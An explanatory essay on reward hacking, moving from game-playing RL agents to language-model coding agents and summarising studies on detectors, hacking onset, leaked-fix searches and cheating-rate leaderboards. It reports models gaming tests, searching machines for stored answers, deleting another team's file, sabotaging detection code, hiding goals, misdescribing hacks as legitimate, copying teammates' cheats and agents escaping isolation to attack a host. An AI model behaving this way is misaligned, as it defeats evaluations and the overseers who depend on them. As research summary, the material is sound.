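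Monitoring during training can catch tricks that nobody foresaw. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six automatic detectors and tests them on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. One detector raises an alarm when the ratio of proxy reward to true performance moves away from its normal value, and another when the correlation between the two falls by more than 0.5. Others check for impossible scores, sudden jumps in reward and unusual sequences of actions.

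Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes by hand. In these, the detectors found 81.7 per cent of the hacking, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct, which means about 22 false alarms for every 100 hacked episodes. The countermeasures that Shihab and colleagues tried reduced hacking by up to 54.6 per cent but lowered performance by 9.1 per cent. The researchers expect the countermeasures to work less well in practice, partly because agents may adapt to the detectors. Three of the environments were built to provoke hacking, so the figures may not apply to ordinary projects.

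The two detectors that compare reward with performance need a measure of the true objective, such as completing the game, and experts had to agree on one for each environment. Where such a measure exists, a designer can get much of the detectors' benefit by logging it next to the reward and keeping it out of training. A plot of the two would show a Mario agent's reward climbing while the share of runs that reach the flag stays near zero. In the same way, the falling win rate exposed the StarCraft agents that farmed shields.

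The log has to be separate from the reward, which it wasn't in the CoastRunners boat race. OpenAI used the game's score both as the reward and as the measure of performance in an internal benchmark of racing games. The circling boat scored higher than human players, so anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have counted it as a success.

A separate log can still miss reward hacking. If it records only whether Mario touched the flag, an agent that farms coins for 395 steps and finishes on the last one counts as a complete success, as does one that slips through a wall. Logging the time taken and the route would reveal both. If the log and the reward use the same image-recognition program to find the flagpole, any scenery the program mistakes for the flagpole will cause the same error in both. Averages also hide rare events. If the agent hacks in one run out of a hundred, a designer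 who watches 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no hacking.

The log also becomes less reliable when a designer uses it to choose between many agents. Suppose a designer trains 50 agents, all of them bad, and the log wrongly shows success for 2 per cent of bad agents. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 looks successful, and the designer will keep that one. Choosing agents by their logged results optimises for the log, even though the log was never used in training. A designer can guard against this by holding back another test, such as a set of levels that no agent has played, and running it only on the agent already chosen.

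## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning do the same?

Language models trained on programming tasks do learn to pass tests without doing the work the tests are meant to check. NIST, the US government's standards body, describes this as a problem that developers have to design their training tasks around. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The behaviour looks different from coin farming, though, and some of its consequences don't arise with a Mario agent.

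### A repository instead of a level

A coding agent follows the same cycle as the Mario agent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a program called a *harness* that gives the language model a task and a set of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to read a file. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text the model receives next. The run ends when the model replies without a command.

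| In the Mario level | In a coding task |
|---|---|
| The level | A repository, meaning the files and history of a software project |
| A button press | A command that reads, edits or runs something |
| The screen | The task, the model's earlier replies and the output of its commands |
| Coins | Passing the tests |
| The flag | A correct fix |

To make a training task, developers usually take a bug that has already been fixed in a public project. They give the model the code from before the fix, along with the bug report. They withhold a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model gets a reward if its version passes these tests, so the tests are a proxy for a correct fix.

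A coin block rewards Mario repeatedly, but a test suite usually rewards a coding agent only once, at the end, so the agent can't build up reward by repeating an action. Tricking the tests is more like reaching a piece of scenery that the image-recognition program mistakes for the flagpole, because the false finish and the real one earn the same reward. The trick earns more on average only when it is easier than fixing the bug. If a model can fix a hard bug in 5 per cent of its attempts and can trick the tests in 50 per cent, the trick earns ten times as much reward on average. It has no advantage on an easy bug.

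A language model has also read a great deal about software, including how testing programs work, before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the Mario agent starts with a table of zeros. A Mario agent pressing random buttons would almost never find the glitch that rewrites the game's memory, but a language model may find an exploit just by recalling something it has read.

Above all, the model can often state that its shortcut wasn't wanted, whereas a Mario agent's table can't hold statements about the agent's behavior. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, until it regularly tricked its tests. When asked about the tricks, it still identified them as reward hacks, but when it judged its own use of them, it described that use as a way of preventing reward hacking.

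### How hacking takes over during training

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most detailed record of hacking as it develops, covering 325 training runs and more than 19 million attempts at programming problems. The runs used two small versions of the open model Qwen3, with a loophole left in the reward on purpose. In most runs, the model could supply its own tests, and passing those earned as much reward as passing the real ones. In the other 20, a program could earn the reward by passing only the few examples printed in the problem, so it could simply store their answers.

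A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or the weaker check. The training method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times, normally 16 in these runs. It then compares each attempt's reward $q$ with the rest of the group:

$$a = \frac{q-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive $a$ more probable and attempts with a negative $a$ less probable.

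The formula reinforces a rare hack most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve. Suppose all 16 programs compile, 15 of them are wrong, and one uses the loophole. The hack earns 3.5 and the others 0.5, so the average is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. The hack's $a$ is then 3.87, and each failure's is −0.26. If eight of the other programs had solved the problem honestly, the hack's $a$ would be only 0.88, the same as each honest solution's.

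Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Onset came earlier in runs that started with the easy problems, a common way to order training, than in runs that used many of the other orderings. They suggest that starting with the easy problems leaves the hard ones bunched together late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks. This explanation fits the arithmetic above.

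Hacking also began earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. Training can reinforce a hack only once it has appeared. If a model hacks in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 per cent chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance.

The learning rate mattered too. A model's hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of when the onset would come, since models that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach it. In the runs that rewarded passing the printed examples, most of the programs that passed only those examples were ordinary wrong answers. Programs that plainly stored the answers were much rarer, but they eventually became dominant. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned the right number for three particular grids and 0 for all others.

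The project's main product is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking before training begins. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else, and how an outcome on one problem shifts those probabilities on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for eight ways of training the larger one, with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Five real training runs gave a worse estimate, with an error of 23.5 per cent, because runs with identical settings vary so much.

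They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, reward hacking began 96.6 per cent later with these orderings than with four standard ones, and before it began the models solved slightly more problems without using the loophole. The delay gives developers more time to stop training, but it does not remove the loophole.

These were small models with written reasoning switched off, and the researchers knew the loophole in advance and could detect its use. Hu and colleagues also saw hacking take over in four somewhat larger open models. They trained the models on a checker with loopholes and kept a stricter one out of training to measure hacking, much as a Mario designer might log how often the agent reaches the flag. In one set of runs, the instructions described the training checker's weaknesses, and the pass rate rose on that checker but stayed near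 zero on the strict one. In another set, hacking emerged in all four models even though the instructions didn't mention it and the models had only read documents about the testing software in earlier training.

### Looking for the answer instead of writing it

A model can also pass the tests by using a correct fix that someone else wrote. When developers reset a project to an earlier date, its stored history sometimes still contains the later fix. A model that finds and copies this fix earns full reward without solving the problem itself.

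Gui came across this while sorting training tasks by difficulty. He then set up a test to count how often models would look for a stored answer when there was none to find. He gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model tried each task three times. He removed the later history, cut off the network and made everything read-only.

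Nearly every model made such attempts. They usually tried to do the task legitimately first and started searching when they got stuck. Gui grades the searches by how far they went beyond what an engineer would normally do. In the mildest, models looked for later versions in the project's history. In more serious ones, they went through the raw storage underneath it, and in the most serious, they left the project and searched the rest of the machine.

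The two tasks on which no model made such an attempt were among the easiest by Gui's measure. One was to correct a malformed email address in a source file, and the other was to add a file-type label for an image format. More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks. The models also differed greatly. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, MiniMax-M3.1-flash ran suspicious searches on nine. Kimi-K2.7-code only checked installed packages, on a task about a faulty build system, where Gui considers such checks ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the same kind of check on that task and did nothing suspicious on the other 19.

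While working on a Linux bug, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote "It's a benchmark setup" in its reasoning and considered that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy of the code it had been given. It worked out a plan itself only after several searches had failed.

Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but he didn't observe their training. Engineers also look up existing fixes, and Gui describes no instruction against it. The objection to the chess test, that nobody had forbidden the engine, therefore applies here too. Some of the commands he counts, such as listing installed software libraries, can be part of honest work. The models also couldn't edit or run the code, so they had fewer honest things to try when they got stuck.

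### How often current models cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

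| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which is a small sample for rare behaviour. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the models near the top is unreliable, though the gap between them and the models at the bottom is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

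The test uses a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would call the loss of that file a negative side effect.

Other tests give very different rates. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, much as the coin-farming agent's behaviour depends on the block as well as the reward code.

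It also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text. With no rule against cheating, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the puzzles but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, so treating the pass rate as a measure of skill would overrate them by more than half.

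Strict instructions, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating. Four seemed to cheat more after being told not to, but the study's 1,518 runs amount to only one for each combination of model, puzzle and set of instructions, so a few chance results could explain the increase.

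If a clear rule removes three quarters of the cheating, much of that cheating probably came from models that treated anything not forbidden as allowed. The remaining cheating is harder to excuse because it breaks an explicit rule.

### What else changes when a model learns to hack

A language model that learns to hack its reward can pick up other behaviors too, whereas a Mario agent that learns to farm coins learns only that. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, gave it documents or instructions describing ways to trick programming tests, and trained it on real Anthropic training tasks that were vulnerable to those tricks.

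The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want. These tests had nothing to do with passing programming tasks, and included questions about the model's goals and requests from people with harmful aims. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When they simply asked what its goals were, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

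Nobody had rewarded any of this. The researchers think it happens because, in the text a model learns from, people who cheat also tend to do other bad things, so training that makes cheating more likely also makes a cheater's other traits more likely.

Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversations like those used in the training, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

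Changing the instructions worked better. In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, for instance because it would help them understand their training tasks. They call this *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent. When hacking is allowed, it is no longer a sign of bad character, so learning to hack is less likely to lead the model to misbehave in other ways.

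Neither the Q-learning rule from the Mario example nor the training here has a term for what the designer intended. The reward code was the same with and without permission, so it rewarded the same hacks. Only the observation differed, because a language model's observation includes its instructions. The Mario agent would treat the sentence "farming is allowed" on its screen as just another pattern of pixels, but a language model connects such a sentence with what it has learned about permission and cheating.

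Permitting a hack doesn't make the program correct, so it doesn't stop reward hacking itself. Forbidding a hack that still earns reward has its own drawback. When Hu and colleagues told their models not to hack, the models hacked later and less often, but they still learned to do it during training. Their written reasoning then often left the hack out or presented it as legitimate. If developers can find the loophole, removing it would avoid the choice between permitting the hack and forbidding it.

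It is less certain how far the November 2025 result extends, because the researchers chose tasks that were easy to hack and made sure the model knew how to hack them. Deng and colleagues cite another Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), as evidence that hacking in training may lead to harmful actions in later use.

### Cheating that passes from one agent to another

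Agents can also pick up a hack from each other without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

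In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| One teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
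| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rate rose from 7 to 44 per cent without any example for the agents to copy. Agents that learned how the system accepted work were more willing to break a rule that was still in their instructions. When agents also saw a cheat succeed, they lost most of their remaining restraint.

Vaid offers two explanations. First, the word "accepted" may act as permission, which agents often mentioned in their written reasoning. Second, the record shows a method that works on a problem where every honest program fails. The label clearly matters, because the same cheat spread less when the record marked it as rejected. But a third of agents still copied the rejected cheat, so the method seems to matter too.

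The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but only within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted a single cheat in each network. None of the work was labelled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

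Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after the same warning. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

The one exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Not every Claude model is as resistant. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 saw ten programs from an agent that had learned to hack in training, then used the same hack in up to 84.9 per cent of its own programs. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the hack in those experiments, but every OpenAI model in Vaid's study could be influenced. The hack in Hu's experiments was in a file that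 looked like an ordinary part of the testing setup, so a model could copy it without noticing anything wrong, whereas Vaid's instructions included a rule against cheating.

Hu and colleagues also passed work down chains of agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's programs. On hard problems, the hack sometimes persisted after the agent that started it had left. With one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hack became more common along the chain, and the justifications written into the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

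Both studies set up the first cheat in most of their experiments, and Vaid's tasks could not be completed honestly. In a less controlled case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

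### Do these models want reward?

An agent that looks for ways to deceive a scorer seems to want a high score. Researchers disagree about whether training produces that desire. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the best-known argument against assuming that it does.

Turner starts from what reward does in training. In the GRPO formula, reward determines $a$, which determines how much more or less probable an attempt becomes. Nothing in that step makes the model want reward. Training strengthens whatever computation in the network led to the rewarded attempt. A Mario agent could therefore collect coins without any notion of reward, just as the CoinRun agent ran to the right without caring about the coin.

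An agent that has never tampered with its reward has therefore never had tampering reinforced, even if tampering would yield an enormous reward. A clever agent might even avoid tampering, because so much reward would change what it cares about. Turner treats caring about reward as one possible result of training, which has to be shown rather than assumed.

That result is more likely for language models than for Mario agents. A language model is trained on thousands of tasks with different tests and different weaknesses, and no single trick works on all of them. The rule "find out how this task is graded and satisfy that" would earn reward on nearly all of them, and a model trained on text about benchmarks and test suites already has the concepts it needs to follow it. If such a rule led to a few successful attempts, training would strengthen it in the way Turner describes. His account of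 reinforcement is therefore compatible with reward-seeking models, and the disagreement is about which rule training tends to find.

Some of the evidence points towards habits. The SimHack simulator predicts when hacking will take over using only the probabilities of three kinds of behaviour and the way they reinforce each other, with nothing that represents a goal. That suits small models that hack in one known way, but it doesn't show that larger models lack goals. The Anthropic result with permission is also hard to explain if models simply seek reward. Both versions of the model earned reward for the same hacks, so a model that had learned only to seek reward should have behaved much the same either way. Instead, the version without permission was far more inclined to sabotage.

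Other findings suggest that agents do something closer to pursuing the grade. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about how the system accepts work raised cheating sixfold, although the agents' networks stayed fixed and no reward was on offer. A habit tied to particular programming problems wouldn't obviously respond to such a sentence. But the agents may have read it as permission to cheat rather than as information about how to earn a reward. Vaid looked for signs of this inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 stands for working alone and 1 for being told that cheating is allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the agents read the sentence as permission.

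The models in Gui's tests also did more than repeat one trick, since they moved on to another place whenever a search failed. But they were looking for the answer to the task, which isn't the same as looking for reward, since a programmer who only wanted to fix the bug might search in the same places.

A test can separate the two accounts only if earning a high grade conflicts with everything else the model might be pursuing. Researchers could tell a model that, just this time, the grader will reward something that no training task rewarded and that the user plainly doesn't want. A model that repeats what training reinforced has no reason to do it, but a model that seeks the grade does. Researchers would need several versions of the test, because an obedient model might also comply if it mistook the description of the grader for an instruction.

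The answer affects which fixes can last. If hacking is a collection of habits, developers can close the loopholes they find and train the habits away one at a time. But a model that looks for whatever the grader accepts would look for another loophole each time one was closed, and would behave best where it predicted that someone would check.
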